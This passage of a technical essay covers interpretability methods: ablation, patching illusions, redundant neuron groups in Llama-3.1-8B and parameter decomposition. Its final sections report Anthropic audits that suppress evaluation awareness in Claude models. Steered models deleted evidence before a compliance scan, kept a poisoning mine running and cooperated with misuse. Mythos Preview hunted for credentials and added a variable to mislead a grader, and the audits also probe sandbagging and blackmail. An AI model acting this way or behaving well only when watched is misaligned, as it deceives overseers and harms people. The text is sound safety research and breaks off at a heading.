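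Li and Janson later proposed choosing between procedures by measuring how much a search algorithm could improve on the hand-found circuit for the Mary-and-John task. Under mean, resample and matched-sentence ablation, the algorithm found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% less loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. They count this in favour of optimal ablation, because careful manual work had presumably found the important parts. But that presumption can't justify trusting a faithfulness score, because the score is supposed to test it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' 2026 results for the same heads suggest that the problem remains, since changing the names in the corrupted sentence was enough to reorder the heads.

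### Patching a direction that does nothing

An intervention can also succeed by making the network work in a way it normally doesn't. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that replace an activation's value along one direction and leave the rest alone. Their smallest example copies its input x through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

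output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

In normal runs, only the third unit carries the input through to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the value from a run on 5, along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the run on 5. The patch produces this output without changing the third unit, because it uses the variation in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second one.

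Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, in an MLP that lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by gradient descent on the effect of patching it. Patching that direction cut the logit difference by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the cut shrank to 13.5%. Patching the entire MLP slightly increased the logit difference. In the same check on a direction in the residual stream, the cut shrank only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

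Makelov and colleagues also found directions in GPT-2 XL that changed the city the model gave for a landmark, and these failed in the same way. This may explain the editing results, because a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction in an MLP. Almost all of the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of that direction. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant route through an MLP that never stored the fact.

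Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to calling any of this an illusion. They applied the removal test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Part of that unit's direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction fails the test too. Wu and colleagues added that the patch in GPT-2 small's MLP changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time, which they read as a failure to find anything.

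Their toy calculation shows that the removal test alone can't settle the matter. The whole-MLP result is harder to dismiss because it doesn't rely on splitting the direction. If the MLP normally passed on the position of the names, replacing all of its activations should have passed on the new position. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning would fail if the MLP contained two directions that both carry the signal and cancel each other. They think this unlikely, since it would have to be true of almost every MLP between two communicating components. They also found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so a successful patch is poor evidence of what the MLP has learned.

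### Activations the network never produces

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats these cases as part of a wider problem. It shows that common interventions often produce activations outside the model's normal range. Resampling can do this too, even though each value comes from a real run. For example, suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

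Such a state is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. It is misleading if it activates a route that natural inputs never use. In one of their examples, a network answers "A" if any of three hidden units is active. The third unit computes

h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

and outputs 0 if the result is negative. Every natural input gives 0 or less. Adding the average difference between A and B inputs to the B input (0, 0, 1, 0) produces (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit now outputs 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, and the network answers "A" through a unit that no real A input activates.

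Grant and colleagues partly address this problem by training the intervention to produce activations close to natural ones that have the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this training reduced the divergence without making the intervention less accurate. However, the training reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and they had no general method for telling the two apart.

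Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) built a test for such methods by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so the models behave as before, but an intervention can activate them. Switching the pathways off again shows which successful interventions depended on them.

Distance from natural activations was a poor way to detect interventions that worked through a planted pathway. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", two common distance measures had AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing, because these interventions were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. DAS was especially prone to succeeding through planted pathways. When the pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on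 this task relied mainly on the pathways. In GPT-2 small, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers cut that share to below 5%.

Liu and Chen propose holding each later neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the effect disappears. This test identified the wrong-mechanism successes with AUCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

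They then ran the check on unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on out-of-range activity. The exception was subject-verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of DAS's remaining successes were suspect after they barred it from the directions most likely to carry the real signal, although nothing confirms that these successes used the wrong mechanism. The low rate elsewhere is evidence only against pathways that push single neurons out of range. When planted pathways kept every neuron within its range, the check caught at most 2.6% of the successes that depended on them.

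## A six-neuron group whose members can replace one another

When several components can do the same job, single ablation can miss all of them, even with a better replacement value. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Six neurons together get the model to follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel, but removing any one of them makes almost no difference.

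### How the search works

Shilov and colleagues ran the model on 10 million prompts, without choosing a behaviour to study in advance, and looked at its MLP neurons at the last token of each prompt. To estimate how much each neuron mattered, they multiplied its activation by the slope of the top prediction's log-probability. They took the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and linked two neurons if they appeared on the same prompts much more often than their separate frequencies would predict. They used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network into tightly connected groups, which they call communities.

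The score uses a slope to estimate the effect of ablating one neuron, so it can be small for a redundant neuron. Taking five neurons from every layer partly avoids this, since a neuron with a small score still qualifies if the other neurons in its layer score lower. The search would still miss a completely dormant backup neuron.

They tested the communities on another 10 million prompts. Their measure was the KL divergence between the intact and altered models' next-token probabilities, which is 0 when the two are identical. If the intact model were certain of one token and the altered model gave it probability q, the divergence would be −ln q. A divergence of 0.2 then means a fall from 100% to 82%, and 0.7 means a fall to 50%. A community passes on a prompt, for a chosen set of its layers, if it meets three conditions:

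- Necessity: setting the community's neurons to zero gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Sufficiency: setting the other MLP neurons in those layers to zero gives a divergence of at most 0.2.
- Layer necessity: setting the community and the other MLP neurons in those layers to zero gives a divergence of at least 0.7.

Without the last condition, any group would look sufficient in layers that the prediction doesn't depend on. The last two tests leave active a few "always on" neurons that score highly on more than a fifth of prompts. Attention and all the other layers keep working too, so a community is sufficient only within its own layers.

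### All 64 subsets

The "an" group has one neuron in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", but removing the six neurons changes it to "crucial". Across 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping them and four always-on neurons while removing the other 86,006 MLP neurons in the same layers gave a median of 0.053.

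Shilov and colleagues then used 100 prompts on which the group had passed the tests. They removed the other MLP neurons in the six layers, as before, and measured every combination of the six neurons. The table shows some of the results, with each neuron identified by its layer.

| Neurons kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
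| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 14 | 0.68 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Single ablation gives every neuron a score of about 0.01 or less, although ablating all six together has an effect of 4.50. Restoring neuron 14 alone recovers 3.88 of this, so a ranking by individual restoration would put it first. But the ranking would not show that restoring neurons 5 and 12 together, without neuron 14, recovers even more. A Shapley value would average neuron 14's effect over all 32 combinations of the other five, which would hide that the effect is 3.88 when the others are ablated and almost nothing when they are intact.

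The full set of results shows which combinations of neurons are enough and which losses are serious, which a ranking of individual neurons cannot show. Two neurons can keep the predictions close to normal. Removing the most damaging pair, 5 and 14, gives a divergence of 0.65, just below the threshold for necessity. On average, a researcher would have to remove at least three neurons to pass that threshold.

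These figures come from a model that had already lost most of the MLP neurons in six layers. The single ablations might give different results in the intact model, where other neurons could help or interfere.

Shilov and colleagues describe the pattern as "redundant voting", in which the neurons make unequal contributions that can partly replace one another. The measurements also fit a backup arrangement. Neuron 14 reads a residual stream that the five earlier neurons have already changed, so it could be responding to their removal. As with the two kinds of OR gate, even a complete table of scores can't distinguish these explanations. To do that, a researcher would have to ablate the earlier neurons while holding neuron 14 at its normal activation.

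By contrast, another community depends heavily on one neuron. Its seven neurons, in layers 23 to 27, help the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as "Delta" from a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe". In the same kind of experiment, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Both communities pass the necessity and sufficiency tests, so those tests don't show whether a group depends on a single member.

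### Finding sets without trying every combination

Testing every subset is easy for six neurons, but 30 neurons have more than a billion subsets. The six layers that contain the "an" group have 86,016 MLP neurons, which can form about 6 × 10^26 groups of six. The search for backups in GPT-2 small avoided this problem by starting from known name movers.

Another approach is to learn from random joint ablations. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) call this component modelling. They ablate a random 5% or 10% of a model's components, record the output for one input, and repeat this tens of thousands of times. They then use linear regression to give each component a weight, and predict the output by adding the surviving components' weights and a constant. For an image classifier with 22,720 filters, the predictions for new random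 subsets had an average correlation of 0.65 with the measured outputs, compared with 0.34 for predictions made by adding up single-ablation effects.

The weights can also help find small sets of components that matter. Shah and colleagues trained another classifier on images in which a blue square marked half of the aeroplanes. Adding the square to test images cut accuracy from 89% to 37%. By comparing the weights for ten pairs of images with and without the square, they found 25 filters whose removal raised accuracy on marked images to 84%. They needed to know the trigger to make this comparison.

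The predictor only adds weights, so it still underestimates redundancy. In an OR gate, ablating A matters only if B is also missing. When each run ablates 5% of the components, each input is missing from about 5% of runs, so A and B each get a weight of about 0.05. The predictor estimates that removing both would lower the score by 0.1, but the true drop is 1. Redundancy in larger groups is even harder to detect, since a random 5% contains three particular neurons in only one of every 8,000 runs. Ablating more components at a time would help, but it would also take the model further from normal operation.

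In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) measured interactions directly, but only where they could change which components were selected. Their components were features of a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates a model's MLPs using features that are mostly inactive. Ablating one feature often had no effect, so they ranked the features by a slope-based estimate, then measured the interaction between each feature near the cutoff and eight features well above it. A feature moved up the ranking if its median interaction was positive.

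On the Mary-and-John task in Llama-3.2-1B, 50 features chosen this way gave a divergence of 1.22, the same as 75 features from the original ranking. However, the 50 features recovered only about 30% of the logit difference, and the advantage disappeared by 200 features. The method can pick up a feature whose effect depends on another feature, but because it treats negative interactions as zero, it gives no extra credit to features that can replace each other.

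The joint effect of ablating several components can be smaller than the sum of their single effects when the components need each other. In an AND gate, each single ablation already destroys the behaviour, so the joint effect is 50% of the sum for two inputs and 33% for three. In an OR gate, the joint effect is larger than the sum, as it is for the "an" neurons. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated pairs and trios of features in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. The joint effect averaged 74% of the sum for pairs and 59% for trios. Kendiukhov takes this as evidence of growing redundancy and of an absence of gates that need several features at once. The results could reflect overlapping damage of some other kind, but they don't rule out features that need each other.

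### Removing a direction from every neuron that carries it

If several neurons write along the same direction, a researcher can remove that direction without identifying the neurons. For an activation vector h and a direction u of length 1, the new activation is

h − (h · u) u

Removing the direction u sets the amount along u to zero and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Suppose six neurons each write 0.5 along u, and a later component works normally as long as the total is at least 1. Removing one neuron lowers the total from 3 to 2.5, so the later component still works normally, but removing the direction lowers the total to 0, which is below the threshold.

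In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) compared the two kinds of ablation in a language model with 125 million parameters. Some of the model's MLP units compute explicit logical combinations, such as "A and not B". One unit in the first layer separates common function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating that unit changed the model's loss by less than 0.001, but removing the corresponding direction from the layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction. Oskin concludes that single-unit ablation understates importance in a redundant network.

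The factor of 148 may exaggerate the direction's importance, because a random direction may carry very little activity. A fairer comparison would use a direction with a similar amount. Removing a direction at one layer also doesn't stop later layers from adding activity along it again. The "an" neurons are spread over 13 layers, so a researcher would probably need to intervene at several points, which would make sense only if the neurons share a direction. Shilov and colleagues suggest that some communities work this way but did not test it.

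### Parts that are unneeded in any combination

Joint ablation can also be part of the definition of a component. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, divide a network's weights instead of its neurons. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. For every input, small trained networks give each piece an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by

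m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays intact, while a piece with g = 0 can be anywhere between fully removed and intact. Training penalises changes in the network's output and also penalises high importance, so it looks for the fewest pieces that keep the output the same. In small artificial networks, this recovered the mechanisms that the researchers expected to find.

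A piece therefore counts as unneeded on an input only if removing it, fully or partly, is harmless no matter which of the other unneeded pieces are removed with it. In the suppressor pair, this rule correctly counts B as needed, because removing B alone lets A spoil the behaviour.

The rule is less helpful for an OR gate. If A is labelled as needed, the output is the same with or without B, so B is labelled as unneeded. The reverse labelling works equally well, and the penalty on importance discourages labelling both as needed. An "unneeded" piece may therefore still contribute, since the label means only that the output doesn't depend on that piece as long as the needed ones stay.

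### Random and worst-case choices

Nobody can test every combination of unneeded pieces, and random samples can miss the combinations whose removal does harm. Suppose 500 unneeded pieces each raise a score by 0.01 and another 500 each lower it by 0.01. Removing each piece with probability one half typically changes the score by about 0.16, because most of the effects cancel. Removing only the 500 that raise the score lowers it by 5.

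Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added a search for the most damaging combination of ablations. In a language model with 67 million parameters, they found about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 were needed at each token. Randomly ablating the unneeded pieces raised the model's loss only from 2.71 to 2.84. Under the worst-case search, the divergence reached 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Ablating certain combinations of pieces that were individually labelled unneeded could still ruin the output.

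The difference also affects explanations of single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a small set of pieces that would preserve this prediction with the others removed, and found six. Four carry the information that "princess" is female, and two respond to the verb "lost". With only these six, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. But when the other pieces to remove were chosen by a search, the probability fell below 0.0005.

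The six pieces are enough to produce "her", but not to suppress pathways that favour other words. When the selection included the worst-case search, it gave a set of 150 pieces, and the probability fell only to 0.443. The search took only four steps, so a longer one might make the larger set fail too.

The "an" neurons have not been tested this way. Their sufficiency test removes nearly all the other MLP neurons in six layers at once, which is only one of the possible combinations. Removing only the six neurons gave a higher median divergence (4.99) than removing almost every MLP neuron in those layers (3.15). This suggests that some of the other neurons make the wrong words more likely. A harder test would keep those neurons while removing the rest.

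Requiring complete robustness may be too strict, because a search can add up thousands of tiny effects that never matter together in normal use. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to the ablations that researchers might realistically perform, on the inputs they care about. That is reasonable for someone editing a model, but which parts count as needed then depends on the intended use.

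### Can any behaviour be assigned to a large enough set?

A whole network is necessary and sufficient for everything it does, so passing both tests means little for a large set. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which someone invents a separate component for every training input, built only to give the right output on that input. Each explanation would then need just one component and would reproduce the output perfectly, but together the components would be a lookup table that wouldn't explain how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues' rule excludes this case because the components invented for other inputs would interfere if left in place.

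For sets of existing neurons, the simplest control is a random set of the same size. Removing six random neurons left most predictions on the "an" prompts almost unchanged. Oskin's experiment shows why the control matters. Removing all the logical units from the 125-million-parameter model raised its loss by 5.16, but removing the same number of ordinary units raised it by 4.63, so the first increase alone is weak evidence that the logical units do something special.

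A search that tries thousands of sets needs a stricter control, because some sets will pass by luck. Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities while keeping each community's size and layers the same. The real communities passed the tests for at least one layer on 9.94% of prompts, compared with 2.91% for the shuffled ones. The search finds more than chance groupings, but a pass on a few prompts is weak evidence for any particular community.

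Minimality limits the size of a set by requiring every member to be needed. In the "an" group, which neurons are needed depends on whether the goal is to preserve the behaviour or to stop it. Neurons 5 and 14 are enough to preserve it, so the other four seem unnecessary for that purpose. But removing only neurons 5 and 14 would leave most of the behaviour in place, because the other four can still support it. The smallest set that preserves a behaviour can therefore be a poor guide to what must be removed to stop it.

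New inputs test whether a set has a general function or only fits the examples used to find it. With the other pieces absent, the six pieces for "her" also produced "her" after "The lady lost", with a probability of 0.895. Random ablation of the six reduced the probability to 0.275. The evidence for the "an" group is stronger because its 8,000 prompts were a random sample of text ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed its tests on them.

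A group of neurons also needs testing on inputs where it should do nothing. The full "an" community was both necessary and sufficient on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". However, that percentage leaves out prompts where the community failed either test, and Shilov and colleagues tested a community only on prompts where at least one member was among the five highest-scoring neurons in its layer. The 99.7% therefore doesn't show that removing the community is harmless on other prompts.

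## Suppressing evaluation awareness in pre-deployment audits

The earlier cases involve small behaviours, such as choosing a name or following "an" with a vowel. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used similar interventions when assessing whether a new model is safe to release. Its researchers put each model through invented scenarios that give it a chance to misbehave. A model may behave well partly because it recognises the scenarios as tests, in which case it could behave worse with real users.

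Anthropic calls a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". It is verbalised when the model's reasoning or response mentions a test, and unverbalised when only the model's activations indicate one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely misbehaved when it described a scenario as a test, but this doesn't show how it would have behaved without that awareness, or whether unverbalised awareness matters too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model describes an attempt to find out by suppressing directions in activation space that seemed related to tests and measuring whether misbehaviour rose. Anthropic later ran similar experiments on Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

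### The difference between steering and ablation

Ablating a direction u removes whatever an activation h contains along it. Anthropic's researchers used steering instead, which subtracts a fixed amount:

h − c u

Steering uses the same strength c at every token, however much of u the activation contains. Suppose one activation has 3 units along u and another has 0.2. Ablation sets both to 0. Steering with c = 1 changes them to 2 and −0.8, so the first keeps most of its signal and the second now carries the opposite signal.

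The meaning of that opposite depends on how the researchers found the direction. They made one vector by taking the model's activations on a sentence about an AI undergoing testing and subtracting its activations on a sentence about an AI having a conversation. Suppressing this vector therefore pushes the model towards representing an ordinary conversation, much as a negative dose in the self-repair experiments supplied the wrong answer's signal. The experiment is a counterfactual test of one alternative value for the direction, rather than a single ablation.

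The strength c must be large enough to have an effect but not so large that the model writes nonsense. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the researchers defined a strength of 1 as the average size of an activation in the model's middle layer. They used 0.1, which was roughly the highest strength they could use before garbled or odd output became noticeable. They computed a vector for every layer, and because the residual stream is a running sum, small changes at successive layers can add up to a large one.

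### Fourteen directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The researchers tested 14 directions in Sonnet 4.5, one at a time. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder. Four of these, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Fictional content and entities", had become more active on misalignment tests during training. They found the other six features by less systematic methods, such as checking which features were active when the model mentioned a test. The remaining four directions were contrasts between pairs of prompts, such as a fictional scenario and a real one.

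The strengths were tuned by trial and error to get the largest visible effect that left the output coherent. The results therefore show what suppression can do, but not how much awareness normally contributes.

The main test used 100 honeypots, scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong when it seems unlikely to be caught. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in more than 80% of them and never took a misaligned action. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention tests significantly less. Suppressing some of them also raised the rate of misaligned actions, to a maximum of 8–9%, though for most directions the rate was zero or between 1% and 5%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering.

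As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random autoencoder features at the same strength. This reduced mentions of tests less and produced no misaligned actions, so the size of the intervention alone can't explain the rise in misaligned actions. However, the four contrastive vectors had different lengths from the features, so they had no matched control. The smallest increases are also weak evidence, since 1% is a single scenario. Even a model with a true rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of taking no misaligned actions in 100 scenarios.

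In one honeypot, the model works for a company and has been sharing its proprietary techniques with students. A compliance scan is due, but a maintenance window lets the model delete the evidence without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refuses to do so. With the testing-against-conversation vector suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. The unsteered response did not mention a test, which Anthropic treats as a hint that unverbalised awareness of being tested contributed to the refusal. But the steered model also deleted the files without reasoning about it, which is unusual for misbehaviour in these scenarios. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every obvious action open to it, or impaired its reasoning.

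Results on other scenarios varied. In 50 research-sabotage scenarios, the model mentioned a test every time and never misbehaved without suppression. With suppression, it took misaligned actions in one or a few of them, while the unsteered Sonnet 4 did so in more than 40%. In an evaluation about financial crimes, the model mentioned a test only 10% of the time, and it never misbehaved, whatever the researchers suppressed.

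An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, saved during training, was more sensitive to suppression. Suppressing almost any of the directions eliminated its mentions of tests, and in some cases made it misbehave more in the honeypots than Sonnet 4 did. Anthropic infers that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways that don't depend on evaluation awareness.

The researchers also tried suppression in 50 automated audits, in which another AI model plays out a scenario over many turns and a grader scores the transcript. They had to lower the suppression strength to keep these longer exchanges coherent. At least two directions, "Fake or suspicious content" and the fictional-versus-real contrast, increased several kinds of concerning behaviour more than random features did. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and did not start pursuing harmful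 goals of its own. In one audit, the model managed a mine and learned that toxic runoff was poisoning villagers. The unsteered model called this a test and refused to continue, while the steered model kept production going and treated the poisonings as an acceptable trade-off.

### Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) and Claude Mythos Preview (2026) report more standardised versions of the experiment. Both versions used only contrastive vectors. The random controls were also contrasts, between sentences unrelated to alignment, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

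| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview (early version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions, suppressed singly | 10 features and 4 contrasts | 4 contrasts | 3 contrasts |
| Strength | Tuned for each experiment | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Random controls | 10 features | Several neutral contrasts | Several neutral contrasts |
| Directions that clearly raised misbehaviour in audits | At least 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Main increase in audits | Compliance with harmful instructions | Cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts | Cooperation with misuse |
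| Misbehaviour in audits after suppression, compared with unsteered models | No higher than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1 | Higher than Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, lower than Sonnet 4.5 | Lower than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |

In Opus 4.6, only the testing-against-conversation vector had a clear effect. Two of the other three came from a varied set of prompts about evaluation and deployment, which might have seemed a more thorough way to capture awareness. An auditor who tried only those two would have concluded that suppression made little difference.

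The researchers also tested Opus 4.6 for research sabotage, framing someone for a crime, blackmail, helping to deceive users, and flattery. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in every test. They then looked for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Suppressing awareness or refusal did not change the model's scores on two sets of biology questions, so they found no evidence of sandbagging.

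For Mythos Preview, the researchers used an automated pipeline to write the contrasting prompts. One vector concerned recognising a test, another having one's outputs monitored, and a third behaving differently when observed. Deception rose slightly in the audits after steering, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it.

### What a rise in misbehaviour shows

When suppressing a direction raises misbehaviour and suppressing random directions doesn't, that direction affects misbehaviour in those scenarios at that strength. It is harder to show that the effect comes from the direction representing that the model is being tested.

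A vector can represent more than its label suggests. If it is an equal mixture of "this is a test" and "be careful", subtracting it weakens both, and the loss of caution could explain all of the misbehaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't rule this out for Sonnet 4.5, but considers it less likely because the contrasting prompts don't refer to good or bad conduct. This argument is weaker for a feature labelled "Fake or suspicious content", since suspicion also helps a model spot harmful requests. It hardly applies to the third Mythos vector, whose prompts describe an agent that changes its conduct when nobody is watching.

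Other experiments on Mythos Preview suggest a second explanation. Researchers took real coding sessions where the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and resampled its next actions. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. None of these directions represents being tested. Suppressing suspicion might have a similar calming effect, which a control based on the contrast between trains arriving and leaving wouldn't detect. Better controls would include directions for calm, caution and general distrust.

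The main increases were in cooperation with misuse, and Anthropic gives two possible explanations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than the audits suggest. Or checking whether a situation is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also make that check with a real criminal. The second explanation would be reassuring about deployment, but the experiment would give the same result under either.

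Evaluation awareness could also affect behaviour through what the model writes. In the Sonnet 4.5 audits, the conditions with fewer mentions of tests tended to have more misbehaviour. Either an internal representation causes both the mention and the good behaviour, or writing "this is a test" itself improves the behaviour. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by suppressing the direction while forcing the response to begin with that sentence, just as holding a backup at its normal output separates its effect from that of the component it replaces.

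Some evidence from runs without steering, where the model produces the activations by itself, supports a modest role for awareness. The researchers recorded how active the four training-related features were in 1,000 honeypot responses from the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misalignment better than chance, but only weakly, leaving most of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

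Anthropic repeatedly treats it as reassuring that a steered new model still behaves no worse than an unsteered older one. This comparison suppresses evaluation awareness only in the new model. The older model may also have behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, so its unsteered score could understate its misbehaviour too. Suppressing awareness in both models would be fairer.

Anthropic concludes overall that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. It adds that this needn't involve strategic deception, since noticing a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. The experiments are consistent with that explanation, but they can't distinguish it from the possibility that the model behaves well because it calculates that it could be caught.

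### When suppression changes nothing

The blackmail test on Opus 4.6 shows why a null result is hard to interpret. Suppressing the testing-against-conversation vector almost eliminated mentions of a test, and the model still didn't resort to blackmail. This doesn't establish that awareness made no difference, because the model may still have been aware of the test without mentioning it. The researchers also applied an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, to 50 random tokens from each response. They counted a response as aware if any description suggested a test. Awareness by this measure was very high without steering, and it fell substantially with steering but remained fairly high.

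If the oracle is right, the suppressed vector was therefore not the only representation that carried the information. Another may have kept the behaviour going, as with an OR gate. The result is also consistent with a model that would refuse blackmail whether or not it recognised a test.

The oracle's absolute rate may overstate evaluation awareness because one positive token out of 50 is enough to flag a response. If each token independently had a 1% chance of a false positive, the oracle would flag 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%, of responses from a model with no awareness. The fall in the rate under steering is better evidence because the same rule applied to both conditions. But if the oracle read activations from the steered run, part of the fall could come directly from the subtraction, without any change in how the rest of the model used the information.

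An obvious next step is to suppress several vectors together, which none of these experiments did. The limit on strength makes this difficult. Four vectors at right angles, each with a strength of 0.1, have a combined length of 0.2, twice what the models tolerated. Keeping the total at 0.1 would mean halving each strength, and the weaker suppression might leave all four vectors working.

### Reading activations in words

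For Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained an early version of the model to turn the activation at a single token into a short description. Anthropic calls this tool an activation verbalizer, its new name for the kind of oracle it used on Opus 4.6. The descriptions can contain made-up details, so Anthropic gives more weight to ideas that recur across several tokens.

The researchers first removed audit scenarios that openly referred to evaluation, then applied the verbalizer just before each of the model's turns. Either the verbalizer's output or the model's own text indicated awareness in 7.6% of turns, mostly without the model mentioning a test. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. The verbalizer's output indicated awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions, so it doesn't describe everything as a test. Anthropic cautions that false alarms may be more common in real conversations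 with higher stakes.

In one audit, a user asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, citing nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer described the exchange as a safety evaluation. This is evidence that the activations contained information about a test, but it doesn't show that this information caused the refusal. The model could have registered that the scenario looked artificial and still refused for the reasons it gave.

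The researchers also tried to detect awareness with a vector built by contrasting prompts with and without an explicit statement that the situation was a test. It agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. The steering vectors came from similar contrasts, so they might miss much of what the verbalizer picks up. The disagreement is a reason not to treat either tool as a direct measurement of awareness, though it doesn't show which one is wrong.

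During training, researchers told Mythos Preview not to use macros, but it used them anyway and added an unused variable, No_macro_used=True, to its script. The verbalizer's output described this as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model's text never mentioned grading. Anthropic did not test whether the hidden reference to a grader affected the output. A researcher could test this by suppressing the corresponding representation and checking whether the model still added the variable.

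### A feature that can promote or prevent the same action

Suppressing a component at only one strength can also give a wrong picture of what it does, if its effect changes with the strength. In a coding session, Mythos Preview needed credentials it didn't have and began searching other processes for them. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Steering against the feature reduced the searching because the model looked for an ordinary way to do the task. Steering towards it also reduced the searching, because the model refused to continue and called the task unsafe.

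Anthropic also reports settings in which moderate steering towards such a feature made a misaligned action more common and stronger steering made it less common, though it doesn't publish those results. It attributes this to the feature representing both the action and the fact that the action is bad, so that weak steering makes the action more salient while strong steering triggers refusal. In support, it notes that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature are all negative and intense, such as "disgusted". However, the similarity is slight, at 0.13 on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

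Some invented numbers show why a single ablation would be misleading:

| Amount of the feature | Model considers the action | Model refuses after considering it | Model takes the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 80% | 25% | 60% |
| 3 | 100% | 80% | 20% |

If the intact model has 1 unit of the feature, ablation cuts the rate of the action from 40% to 10%, so the feature promotes the action under the marginal-ablation definition. Raising the feature to 3 units would also cut the rate, to 20%. If the intact model has 3 units instead, ablation lowers the rate by only 10 points and the feature looks unimportant, but suppressing a third of it would triple the rate to 60%. Auditors therefore need to measure the rate at several feature strengths to describe the feature correctly.

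Each experiment on the awareness vectors also used only one strength, so the results don't show whether a lower or higher strength would have had a larger, smaller or opposite effect.

### Criticism and newer models

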